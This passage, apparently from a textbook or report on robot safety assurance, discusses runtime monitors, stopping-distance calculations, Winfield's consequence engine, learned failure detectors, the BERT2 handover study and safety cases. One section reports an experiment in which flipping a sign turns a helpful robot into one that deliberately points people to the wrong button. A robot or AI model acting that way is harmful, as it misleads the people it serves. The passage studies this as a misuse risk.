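After the fourth event, the monitor triggers a fallback action, such as stopping the robot and calling staff, but by then the robot is already in the corridor. If the monitor receives the command to enter before the motors do, it can hold the robot at the entrance instead.

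A monitor can never detect violations of some conditions. "The robot eventually delivers every order" is one example, because a very late order might still arrive. If the engineer adds a 20-minute deadline, the monitor can report a violation at minute 20.

In *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) describe using monitors in an automated manufacturing competition to check whether robots kept to limits on speed and on distance from people. They also describe how a monitor can check whether a component did its job, for instance whether the movement software brought the robot to its destination.

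Monitors can also check the assumptions behind a proof. In the corridor example, if a stretcher moves faster than the model allows, a monitor could report that the proof no longer applies. Fisher and colleagues make the same point about the assumptions behind a regulator's approval. When one of them fails, the robot is operating outside the conditions that the regulator approved, though it may still be safe.

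A monitor has to predict some problems early enough to respond to them. For example, while a drone still has enough charge to get home, its monitor has to estimate whether the battery will last for the rest of the mission and the return flight.

### Warnings, filters and fallback controllers

A monitor that only warns leaves the decision to a person. This suits problems that develop slowly, such as a battery losing capacity, but does little good if nobody is free to respond.

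A filter, such as the one that turns "forward" into "stop" near a person, replaces only forbidden commands and passes all others through unchanged.

A switch transfers control from the main controller to a simpler one that engineers trust, often because they have verified it. For example, a learned controller might steer the robot through the ward, with a short hand-written program as a backup that slows the robot down, pulls it over to the wall and stops it. The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent the harm, so the monitor has to check whether the robot could still stop safely if the switch came one cycle later. The monitor also needs a stricter condition for switching back, or the robot may keep alternating between the two controllers.

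All three depend on sensors. If the monitor uses the same camera as the controller, it will probably miss the same beds the controller misses. A separate sensor, like the laser scanner in the car factory that Huck and colleagues describe, reduces this risk.

### Why a monitor can be too late

A robot needs time to react and distance to brake. At speed v, with a delay t and a braking deceleration a, its stopping distance is

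v·t + v²/(2a).

At 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 s and braking at 1 m/s², this is

1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5²/2 = 0.45 + 1.125 = 1.575 m.

If the monitor first detects a person 1 metre ahead, the robot can't stop in time. It travels 0.45 metres before it starts to brake, then brakes over the remaining 0.55 metres and hits the person at about 1.07 m/s. A faster computer wouldn't prevent the collision, because the robot needs 1.125 metres to stop even with no delay. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, they cover another 1.8 metres in the 1.8 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the monitor has to detect them at least 3.375 metres away.

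Engineers can turn the formula round to get the highest speed at which the robot can stop within a distance d:

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2ad).

For d = 1 metre, this gives about 1.14 m/s. A filter could enforce this limit wherever a door frame or other obstacle might hide a person standing still until the robot is a metre away.

Before deployment, the developers still have to know where those places are, choose the brakes, sensor range and speed limits, and decide what the robot should do instead of the forbidden action. Stopping, for example, doesn't help against the fast stretchers that Kim and colleagues simulated. A monitor can detect this danger, but if the robot is too far from the nearest side room, no fallback action will help. The developers therefore have to decide at design time whether the robot should use that corridor at all.

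### Winfield's consequence engine

A robot can avoid some of these situations if it predicts them. The roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues built a module called a consequence engine, which simulates what would happen after each action available to the robot. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* describes how it works:

1. The engine takes the list of available actions before the robot chooses one.
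2. It simulates each action with an internal model of the robot, the people and the surroundings.
3. It scores the outcome for each of them. For example, being safe scores 0, a collision 4, and falling into a hole 10.
4. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine permits all actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it permits only the actions with the least dangerous outcome for the human.
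5. The robot chooses among the permitted actions in the usual way, for example by taking the one that brings it closest to its goal.

Suppose a person is walking towards a hole. The engine predicts a score of 10 for the person if the robot carries on to its goal, and 4 if the robot steps into the person's path and they collide. The engine permits only the second action because its score is lower, even though the robot normally has to avoid collisions.

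The engine scores possible futures while the robot runs. It compares one predicted future for each action, whereas expected desirability averages many futures of one controller. The engine doesn't use probabilities, so it can't distinguish a likely accident from an unlikely one unless its designers build the difference into the scores.

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on small, simple robots called e-pucks. One e-puck had to reach a target without falling into a hole, while others stood in for humans. When one "human" was in danger, the robot diverted it every time. When two were in danger, it rescued at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent. The results depended on noise and on which "human" moved first, and the robot did not always have time to reach both.

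### What the verification proved

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield wanted to prove that such an engine makes the right choices. Their model checker works on Java programs and needs a finite number of states, so they rewrote the engine in Java and replaced the arena with a 5 × 5 grid. The grid has a hole in the middle, and the robot and two humans start along one side. At each step, the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50 percent chance of moving towards the hole.

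The new version's engine also compares actions differently. The e-pucks added up weighted scores, but the new version first keeps the actions that are best for the humans and only then considers the robot. For example, one action might lead to a human collision (4) and leave the robot safe (0), while another leaves the human safe (0) but sends the robot into the hole (10). An unweighted sum favours the first action, and the new version chooses the second. A weighted sum can also choose the second, for instance if the human's score counts three times.

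The model checker proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because in some situations the hole lies between the robot and the human, and the robot can't get there in time.

The researchers therefore proved a weaker property for each human. If the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never come to believe that the human has fallen into the hole. They then used a probabilistic model checker to calculate each human's probability of falling, which is 0 for human 1 and 0.71875 for human 2.

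The property holds for human 2 too, even though they fall into the hole about 72 percent of the time. The robot always moves first to the same far corner, the closest safe square to its goal, and from there the hole blocks its way to human 2. It never has a safe path when it would need one, so it never breaks the rule. The researchers note that the result would change if the robot chose at random among equally good squares. The figure describes this crude grid and does not estimate how often such an engine fails on a real robot.

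A second proof had no grid, and the engine chose among four abstract actions. Each action could lead to any combination of four outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the human has a collision, or the robot has a collision. This gives 2^16 = 65,536 cases. In all of them, the engine chose an action it predicted would put the human in the hole only if it predicted the same for every other action.

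This proof covers the engine's choices, given its predictions. If the simulation wrongly predicts that someone will stop, the engine may follow its rules correctly and still let the person fall. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it may choose an action that is harmless now but leads to a situation where every option is bad.

### An ethical layer that makes its own plans

A module that only removes actions can't help if the controller proposes nothing useful. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues added a planner in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that suggests three points where the robot could intercept a person if the simulation predicts that they will come too close to danger under all the controller's proposals. The layer ranks all the options by Asimov's laws, like the governor that Dennis and Fisher describe. It also logs its predictions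 and comparisons so people can reconstruct each decision afterwards.

The researchers tried this with two small humanoid NAO robots, one standing in for a human. The ethical robot walked into danger when the "human" ordered it to, but ignored the order when it had to stop the "human" from walking there. In one rescue, errors in the predicted walking times made the robot arrive from the side instead of standing in the path. It still succeeded because it revised its plan about once a second. An extra rule that favoured arriving early led to a cleaner interception, but much closer to the danger. The paper reports only one demonstration for each setting, so it doesn't give a success rate.

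The robots moved at only 2 and 4 centimetres per second. A delivery robot that travels at 1.5 m/s and makes one decision a second covers 1.5 metres between decisions. If that wait is added to the 0.3-second delay, its stopping distance rises from 1.575 to 3.075 metres. An engine this slow could help choose a corridor, but the robot would still need a faster monitor for people who step out in front of it.

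The proofs were also slow when the robot had more than two tasks to choose from. With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states, and each of three properties took less than a minute to prove. With three tasks, Bremner and colleagues gave up after a week. They then assumed that if task 1 is safer than task 2 and task 2 is safer than task 3, task 1 is also safer than task 3. This reduced the model to about 1.7 million states, and each proof took between 64 and 77 hours. The researchers consider three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three, but in the rescue experiments the robot chose among five. They suggest that a runtime monitor could check the assumptions.

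### The same machinery with another aim

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, object that anyone who builds an ethical robot has also done most of the work of building an unethical one. In their experiment, a NAO robot assists a "human" who has to choose between two buttons. The robot knows which one is correct. It can go to either button, point to either one, or do nothing. For each option, it predicts where it and the human would end up.

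The desirability of an outcome for the human or the robot is

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is their final distance from the wrong button. Someone standing on the wrong button gets about 0.08, and someone one metre away gets almost 1. A single line of code determines whose desirability counts:

| Robot | Value it maximises | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q of the human | Pointed to the correct button when the human headed for the wrong one |
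| Competitive | q of the robot | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the human did |
| Aggressive | −q of the human | Pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the correct one |

Adding a minus sign is enough to turn the helpful robot into one that deliberately misleads people. The aggressive robot needs the same accurate predictions as the ethical one, so better predictions would make both more effective. Vanderelst and Winfield consider a technical safeguard that requires a robot to confirm its rules with a secure server before it can operate. They doubt this would stop determined designers or hackers, and call for legislation.

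This is an objection to relying on ethical robots as a protection against misuse. The engine may still work well for a hospital that installs it honestly. But the hospital needs to know that the robot is running the version of the software that engineers verified, because a proof about the first row of the table doesn't apply to the third. A simple distance filter has less in it to misuse, since it contains no model of what people want or how to influence them.

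### Predicting the failures of learned controllers

The monitors described so far need a condition that someone has written down. Nobody can list all the ways a large learned controller might go wrong, so researchers have built detectors that learn or measure the signs of failure. Most recent work concerns vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), such models succeed in 80 to 90 percent of attempts at familiar tasks, but in only 30 to 60 percent of attempts at unfamiliar ones.

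*SAFE* trains a small network on successful and failed runs from several tasks. The network reads the controller's internal signals and outputs a failure score. In simulation, the simpler version reached an average ROC-AUC of 81 percent on familiar tasks and 78 percent on unfamiliar ones. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so random guessing gives 50 percent.

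*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) uses two measures that require no examples of failure. The first is how far the controller's internal signals are from those it produced on its training data. The second is how much successive plans disagree, since the controller plans several movements, carries out the first few, and then plans again. If one plan moves the arm left and the next moves it right, the controller is probably in trouble. The detector raises an alarm if either measure exceeds its threshold.

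The area under the precision-recall curve is high if a detector catches most failures with few false alarms. On real robot arms, this area was 0.86 to 1.00 on four tasks with one controller, but only 0.63 to 0.81 on three of the same tasks with another. The rival methods, which sample many possible movements at each step, were too slow to run in real time.

Combining detectors can increase false alarms. If each of two detectors raises a false alarm in 5 percent of successful runs, together they may do so in up to 10 percent. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) mentions this risk for Sentinel, a monitor that uses one detector for erratic movements and another for a robot that keeps acting without making progress.

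### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal prediction can limit false alarms. In the simplest version, developers record 99 successful runs and note each run's highest failure score. To keep the false-alarm rate to at most 10 percent, they set the threshold at the 90th-lowest of these scores. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so it has a 10 percent chance of exceeding the threshold.

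This does not limit the number of missed failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses a threshold that has to meet both a target for false alarms and a target for the share of failures detected before they happen. If the data do not support both, the method gives no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the target.

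When it did give a threshold, it met both targets in every experiment on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40 to 86 percent of cases and the early-detection target in 57 to 90 percent. The simple method above met its false-alarm target on unfamiliar tasks in at most 21 percent of cases.

Changed surroundings cause similar problems. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the *SAFE* detector on a real robot arm with clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. For one controller, the detector's F1 score averaged 0.41 over nine thresholds. Always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. Adding altered scenes and instructions to the detector's training and calibration data raised its score to 0.54. For a second controller, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to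 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

### How early the warnings come

An alarm is useful for prevention only if it comes before the failure. Podolinsky and colleagues marked when each failure began and measured the share that a detector caught by then. They averaged this share over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. A coin toss at the start of each run would score 20 percent on this measure. On unfamiliar tasks, their detector, VLA-TuG, and a version of *SAFE* scored as follows:

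| Unfamiliar element | VLA-TuG | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Task (simulated) | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| Combination of familiar elements (simulated) | 47.0% | 41.2% |
| Skill (simulated) | 39.0% | 30.1% |
| Task (real robot) | 25.8% | 25.1% |

The real-robot results are not much better than a coin toss, but they are noisy because only 12 to 14 successful runs were available to set each threshold.

Other studies measure warning time less strictly. At its most accurate threshold, the detector in *FailureSpot* (2026) raises its alarms before the average start of a failure, which does not rule out late alarms in individual runs. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports that its best average detection time is shorter than a successful run, but an alarm within that time could still come after the damage.

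Even an early alarm may leave too little time to intervene. In the real-robot data of Podolinsky and colleagues, more than half the failures were failed grasps, which began after 4.7 seconds on average. An alarm a tenth of a second before the failure begins counts as early, but the delivery robot in the stopping example takes 1.8 seconds to stop.

### When failures are rare

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how often the robot fails. If π is the share of runs that fail, β the share of failures the detector catches, and α the share of successful runs with a false alarm, then the share of correct alarms is

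πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

Suppose β is 50 percent and α is 30 percent. If 58 percent of runs fail, as in Podolinsky and colleagues' main simulated data, about 70 percent of alarms are correct. If only 1 percent fail, which would match Toyota's figure for Potaro, the share drops to 1.7 percent. With 480 deliveries a day, staff would receive about 145 alarms, of which two or three would be real, and would soon start to ignore them. A detector for a reliable robot therefore needs either a far lower false-alarm rate than these studies usually consider or a fallback that does little harm when used unnecessarily, such as slowing down briefly.

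These detectors also predict only what their developers count as failure. In these studies, that means a robot arm did not complete its task, so the detectors would not raise an alarm about a delivery robot that frightens patients.

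## Combining the evidence in a decision to deploy

The hospital has to make one decision from five kinds of evidence that differ in almost every respect:

| Evidence | Question answered | Inputs needed | Form of the result | Typical blind spot | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Does the model meet the specification in every case it covers? | A model and a precise specification | "Yes", a counterexample, "don't know" or a probability | Anything missing from the model or the specification | At design time, once a model exists |
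| Test runs | What did the controller do in the chosen conditions? | A working controller, and a simulator or a robot | Records of runs and estimated failure rates | Rare failures and conditions nobody tried | Late in the design, with real trials last |
| Expected desirability | How good are the controller's likely futures on average? | A simulator, the probabilities of situations, and people's utilities | One number per design | Rare catastrophes and anything the utility omits | Before the choice between designs |
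| Human judgement | Would the people concerned accept these futures? | Those people, and futures to show them | Ratings, choices and objections | Anything people can't see or don't think of | From the first requirements onwards |
| Runtime monitoring | Is the robot breaking a condition now? | Stated conditions or a trained detector, and working sensors | An alarm or an intervention | Conditions nobody wrote down, and dangers detected too late | During operation |

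The hospital can't add up a proof, a failure rate and a nurse's objection because they have no common unit. But it can compare the results of two methods that address the same question.

### Three methods on one handover

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) makes this comparison for BERT2, the humanoid torso that hands table legs to a person. The team examined the handover using probabilistic model checking, simulation and experiments with the real robot. Their main requirement was a success rate of at least 95 percent for factory use, or 60 percent for a research prototype. They chose a rate rather than a yes-or-no requirement because two models can produce the same yes-or-no result and still differ in important ways.

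The first model gave a success rate of almost exactly 100 percent. It assumed that the person always did everything right and that the gaze, hand pressure and hand position sensors were each correct 95 percent of the time, a figure that was a guess. The modelled robot could keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds before timing out, so a few wrong readings hardly affected the success rate.

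In simulation, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. The robot sometimes dropped the leg before the person could take it, a possibility the researchers had not considered. They also had to rewrite the program that checked the runs, because it started checking only after the sensors reported that the person was ready, when the robot might already have dropped the leg.

They then had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times. It dropped the leg three times, so the simulator had underestimated its grip. Next, ten volunteers each did ten handovers after some practice, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot dropped the leg twice, failed to detect the person's pull seven times, and misjudged the position of the hand three times. The simulator's success rate was close to this, at 80 percent, but its failures were dropped legs, while ten of the twelve real failures were sensor errors.

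Webster and colleagues revised the simulator first. They gave it more realistic weights, materials and joint limits, made its motion tracking lose the leg occasionally, and let the simulated person pull more gently. In 500 new runs, the success rate was 87.8 percent. One run also revealed a new fault. When the robot's motion planner did not respond in time, the control program crashed because it had no code to handle this.

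Putting the measured sensor errors into the formal model changed almost nothing at first, and the success rate stayed near 100 percent. The researchers had measured how often a sensor error ruined a whole handover, but the model applied this rate to every single reading and let the robot try again. They changed the model so that it read each sensor once per handover, then added the dropped legs and the crash. The result was

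(91/98) × (95/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880.

The factors are the chances that the pressure sensor works, the position sensor works, the robot keeps its grip, and the motion planner responds. All three methods now give about 88 percent, which is enough for a prototype but not for the factory.

### How much the agreement is worth

Webster and colleagues conclude that the agreement makes the experimental result more trustworthy. This seems too generous, because they tuned both models with failure rates from the same experiment. If the true success rate were 83 percent and the volunteers had been lucky, both models would have reproduced the inflated rate. By the usual statistical methods, 88 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 80 to 93 percent, so agreement to within 0.2 percentage points is little evidence of accuracy.

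The disagreements were more valuable because they led the researchers to the dropped legs and to the mistake in how the model used sensor errors. The larger number of simulated runs exposed the crash, which 100 real trials could easily have missed. By the rule of three, 100 trials without a crash show only that the crash happens in less than about 3 percent of handovers.

The researchers also checked other requirements, without trying to reconcile the results. Several of them show how much a result depends on what each method was able to test:

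| Requirement | Model checking | Simulation | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person is not ready, do not let go | Always met | Met in 53 of 53 | No case arose |
| If the person is ready, let go | 88% | Met in 446 of 446 | Met in 88 of 98 |
| Always let go, refuse or time out | 99.8% | Met in 499 of 500 | Met in 93 of 93 |
| Start at restricted speed | Not in the model | Met in 437 of 500 | Met in 78 of 98 |
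| Move the hand slower than 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | Not in the model | No case arose | Met in 90 of 90 |

(For the restricted speed, the paper's text gives 78 violations, but its table lists 78 passes, which fits the simulation better.)

"Always met" in the first row is one of the weakest results in the table. In the model, the person always looked, pulled and held the leg when the time came. The researchers also set the chance that a sensor wrongly reports readiness to zero, because they had seen no such error. But every volunteer was ready every time, so the error could not have occurred. The robot might still drop a table leg on a distracted person's foot.

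In the second row, the two columns have the same label but measure different things. The simulation met the requirement every time because its checking program counted the person as ready only if the sensors indicated it, so a sensor error could not count as a violation. In the real trials, people judged readiness by watching, and the robot failed the requirement ten times.

If results still differ after several revisions, Webster and colleagues suggest claiming only what all the methods support. With estimates of 92, 93 and 98 percent, the claim would be "at least 92 percent". The claim holds if at least one estimate is not too high, but fails if all the methods omit the same danger. That is more likely when the same people build all the models from the same assumptions.

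### What developers reported doing

Formal models seem to be much rarer than tests in ordinary development. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) asked developers how they checked autonomous components during development. Simulation-based testing made up 20 percent of the methods named, unit and integration testing 19 percent, and manual reviews or inspections 18 percent. Automated model analysis, the category closest to model checking, made up 3 percent. A few respondents also mentioned having stakeholders inspect the results or comparing the system with a human.

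Only 34 people answered this question, and each could name several methods. The 3 percent is a handful of answers, and one or two more replies could have changed the order of the top three. The survey ran from April to June 2019, earlier than the publication date suggests, and only 12 percent of the components it covered used machine learning. Forty percent of the respondents who named their industry worked in space, and the researchers recruited many participants through their own contacts, so the survey is a poor guide to hospital robots today.

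Other answers suggest that many teams had no special procedure for autonomy. Of 32 respondents, 56 percent said they specifically checked the autonomous functions. Of 41 respondents, only 24 percent said their system had gone through certification. When a component misbehaved in operation, the most common response was to notify a human operator.

### Joining results from different parts

Researchers have not settled how to combine several results into one conclusion. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2024 workshop that discussed eleven systems, including the BERT2 handover. It lists several open questions: whether some methods deserve more confidence than others, whether anyone can calculate an overall confidence, and whether two methods applied to one system check the same property. The second row of the handover table is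 an example of the last problem.

One approach is to validate each part of the robot with a different method. Engineers give each part an assumption and a guarantee, and one part's guarantee has to cover the next part's assumption. For the delivery robot, the camera system might guarantee that it reports every approaching bed. The corridor controller assumes this and guarantees that the robot never enters the corridor while a bed is coming. Engineers can prove the controller's guarantee by model checking, but they have to test the camera system.

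Even with a flawless proof, the combined claim is only as strong as the camera tests. Suppose the camera recognises all 300 beds in a fair test. By the rule of three, it could still miss up to 1 percent of beds. If the robot meets a bed in 5 percent of its deliveries and relies on the camera each time, up to 1 delivery in 2,000 could end with the robot and the bed stuck in the corridor. In a fleet that makes 480 deliveries a day, this could happen about once every four days.

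Evaluators can calculate a rough lower limit on overall confidence if they have a confidence figure for each part of the evidence. If a conclusion depends on five claims and people are 95 percent sure of each, the chance that all five are true is at least 1 − 5 × 0.05, or 75 percent. If the doubts are independent, the chance is about 77 percent. But this method requires a number for the reliability of a proof's assumptions, and such numbers are usually guesses.

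In another of the workshop's examples, the developers of a space robot that grasps debris combined proofs, runtime monitors, simulation and a physical testbed. They found that requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware. Farrell and colleagues also warn that a change in the robot, its surroundings or the law can invalidate earlier results. Developers therefore need to know which evidence depends on which part, so that they don't have to repeat all their validation work when they install a new camera, for example.

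### Qualifying a robot like a pilot

Airlines let pilots fly without testing them in every possible situation. People trust a pilot who has shown acceptable behaviour within defined limits, and *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) suggests that confidence in autonomous systems could grow in a similar way. The paper discusses spacecraft that would change their own functions to explore places no spacecraft has visited, such as the Oort cloud at the outer edge of the Solar System. Engineers can't write complete requirements for such a mission before launch, so the paper treats validation as more important than verification.

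For the delivery robot, this supports a staged release. It might start in staff corridors at night, then work there during the day, and enter the wards only after it has done well in both. Ono and colleagues call a similar practice "test-while-you-fly", in which a mission validates some abilities only when it starts to need them. They think it could suit a slow planetary rover but not a flyby, where everything has to work the first time. A hospital robot is closer to the rover in most respects, because staff can take it out of service for a week. But a collision with a frail patient is more like the flyby, so the hospital needs evidence about collisions before the first stage.

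An examiner who sees a pilot handle a light and a strong crosswind can reasonably expect the pilot to handle a moderate one. Grimm, Hartzog and Smart (2017), in *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems*, point out that the same assumption usually isn't safe for autonomous systems, because their response to an intermediate case may not lie between their responses to the cases on either side. A robot's driving test therefore has to include many more situations than a human's. A mistake also affects more people, because every robot in the fleet runs the same controller.

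### A safety case for the delivery robot

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its authors begin with one overall claim and divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one directly. They often diagram the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which shows how the claims, evidence and assumptions connect. The developers of an underwater vehicle in Farrell and colleagues' report used this notation, and the developers of a mine-inspection drone also built their work around a safety case.

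For the delivery robot, the overall claim might be: "The robot is acceptably safe when it carries medicines through the corridors and wards on its approved map." A short, invented case could support it as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can stop before it hits a person standing around a blind corner | Proof that a filter keeps it below 1.1 m/s where it can see only 1 metre ahead; braking tests on every type of floor | The robot reacts within 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s² |
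| Its scanner detects people | Real trials with people who stand, sit, lie on the floor or use crutches | The trials include the kinds of patients on these wards |
| It does not hold up a bed in an emergency | Model checking of the corridor rule; simulated runs with extra beds, corrected for their number; rehearsals with staff | The camera recognises every type of bed the hospital uses |
| If a part fails, the robot stops and staff can push it aside | Tests in which engineers disable one part at a time | Someone on each shift knows how to release the brakes |
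| Staff will find out if an assumption stops being true | Tests of the runtime monitor; a rule that every software update needs a new review | The monitor does not rely only on the controller's camera |

Setting out the case this way makes it easier to challenge, which is much of the reason to do it. A nurse might object that agency staff on the night shift don't know how to release the brakes. An engineer might ask how the robot would protect someone who walks towards it, since the first claim covers only people who stand still.

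Critics should also look for missing claims. The table does not cover medicines that reach the wrong ward or that a visitor takes from the robot, and either event could injure someone. Proving or testing the five listed claims would not reveal these gaps. Finding them requires people who know how medicines cause harm in hospitals.

Each piece of evidence also needs a reason to trust it. Webster and colleagues cite Hawkins and others, who recommend giving these reasons in a separate confidence argument. For example, the safety argument might use a simulated failure rate, and the confidence argument would explain how well the simulator has matched the real robot. The comparison of methods for BERT2 belongs mainly in the confidence argument.

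### The place of the desirability score

An expected desirability of 0.85 does not support any of the five claims in the table, because good deliveries can offset rare injuries in an average. For the third claim, the hospital needs the rate of blocked beds in emergencies. People give futures with a blocked bed a low rating, but good deliveries can offset those ratings in the average too.

Developers can use the score to support the claim that this design is better than the alternatives that also meet every safety claim, and better than having staff carry everything. They can also use it to help justify a compromise. Suppose that lowering the top speed from 1.5 to 1.2 m/s makes deliveries take a minute longer, but patients rate the slower futures higher because the robot startles them less. Their ratings are a good reason to choose the lower speed, as long as the safety claims hold at both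 speeds.

Developers can learn from the individual futures behind the score even when the average isn't useful. If people give a very low rating to a future in which the robot traps a patient in a toilet by waiting outside, the developers have found a hazard to add to the safety case. They then need a rule and tests for it, because the next simulation may contain a different mixture of futures, and the hazard could go unnoticed again.

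### Showing a good-faith effort

A safety case can look convincing even if its writers mean different things by the same word. A nurse may use "bed" to mean a cot, a stretcher or a bed with a drip stand, but the robot may recognise only the outline of a standard bed. Grimm and colleagues consider this gap between human language and machine sensing the central difficulty in building reliable autonomous systems. Their framework lets developers document that they made a reasonable effort to close it.

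The people who plan the application, whom they call procurers, first describe the job at four levels:

- Terms are the objects, actions and properties that matter, such as "person", "patrol" and "dim".
- Semantics are the relationships between them, such as "confront a person after detecting one".
- Assumptions are the expected ranges, such as the size of the boxes in a warehouse.
- Scenarios are complete examples of what the system should do from start to finish.

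The developers then state how the machine will recognise or carry out each term, and write tests for every level. In the paper's example of a robot that guards a factory, a "person" is a person-shaped blob in an infrared camera, and "equipment" is an obstacle that a laser detects at knee height. These definitions show where the robot might fail. The laser has trouble with tall, thin objects and bright daylight, so the procurer can ban such objects and sunlit areas, or the developer can add another scanner.

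The exercise also exposes faults in the logic. The robot is supposed to confront anyone it detects, but the description does not include remembering whom it has already confronted, so it would confront the same person repeatedly. The procurer has to add the action "track".

Grimm and colleagues classify failures by what went wrong between the people involved. A syntactic failure is a mismatch between a human term and what the sensors measure, such as when a robot does not recognise a cot as a bed. In a semantic failure, the logic does not express what people intended. In a testing failure, a necessary test was missing or invalid. In a warning failure, nobody told the users about an avoidable problem. If Potaro's makers had known that patients would not step aside and had not told the hospital, that would have been a warning failure. But the assumption that patients would step aside failed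 when Toyota tried the robots around them, so a missing test is the better description.

The framework assumes that the developers are honest and competent. It produces a record of what they did, and a robot with an excellent record may still be dangerous. But investigators can learn from an accident by checking the record to see whether the developers overlooked a situation or tested it badly. A further proposal is that developers share their test sets and add each newly discovered failure, so that the sets gradually become a standard.

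### Standards and negligence

Webster and colleagues based several of their requirements on international standards for industrial robots (ISO 10218), personal care robots (ISO 13482) and collaborative robots (ISO 15066). They worked from editions published from 2011 to 2016, so a developer today needs the current ones. Each handover has to meet the requirements they derived. A hand moving at 400 mm/s next to someone's face breaks the 250 mm/s limit, even if the other handovers go well and the average desirability is high.

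The requirements still did not define "too close" or "ready" in terms of the robot's sensors, so the researchers had to decide what they meant. They attribute this vagueness partly to the standards being general. Two manufacturers could therefore test different things and both claim to meet the same requirement, so a hospital should ask to see the definitions as well as the results.

Negligence law comes closer to an expected-utility calculation. As Grimm and colleagues describe it, courts compare a foreseeable risk with the burden of preventing it, and someone who skips a precaution is negligent if the risk was greater. Suppose a robot has a 10 percent chance of injuring someone at one corner over its working life, the harm would amount to $100,000, and a $2,000 ceiling camera would prevent it. The expected harm is $10,000, so leaving out the camera would probably count as negligent.

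This comparison multiplies probabilities by harms, as expected desirability does, but it concerns one precaution at a time. The manufacturer would need to address whether the same robot with a camera would have been safer at a reasonable cost. An overall score of 0.85, or even a higher score than every rival's, would not settle that. Developers can find out by running the design with and without the camera in the same simulated situations, and they can keep the result as evidence of why they installed the camera or left it out.

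Courts also expect designers to anticipate reasonably likely misuse. In a hospital, this might include a child who climbs on the robot, a visitor who hangs a heavy bag on it, or a patient who holds on to it for support. Developers who simulate only people who behave as intended, as in the BERT2 study's typical use case, have no evidence about these misuses.
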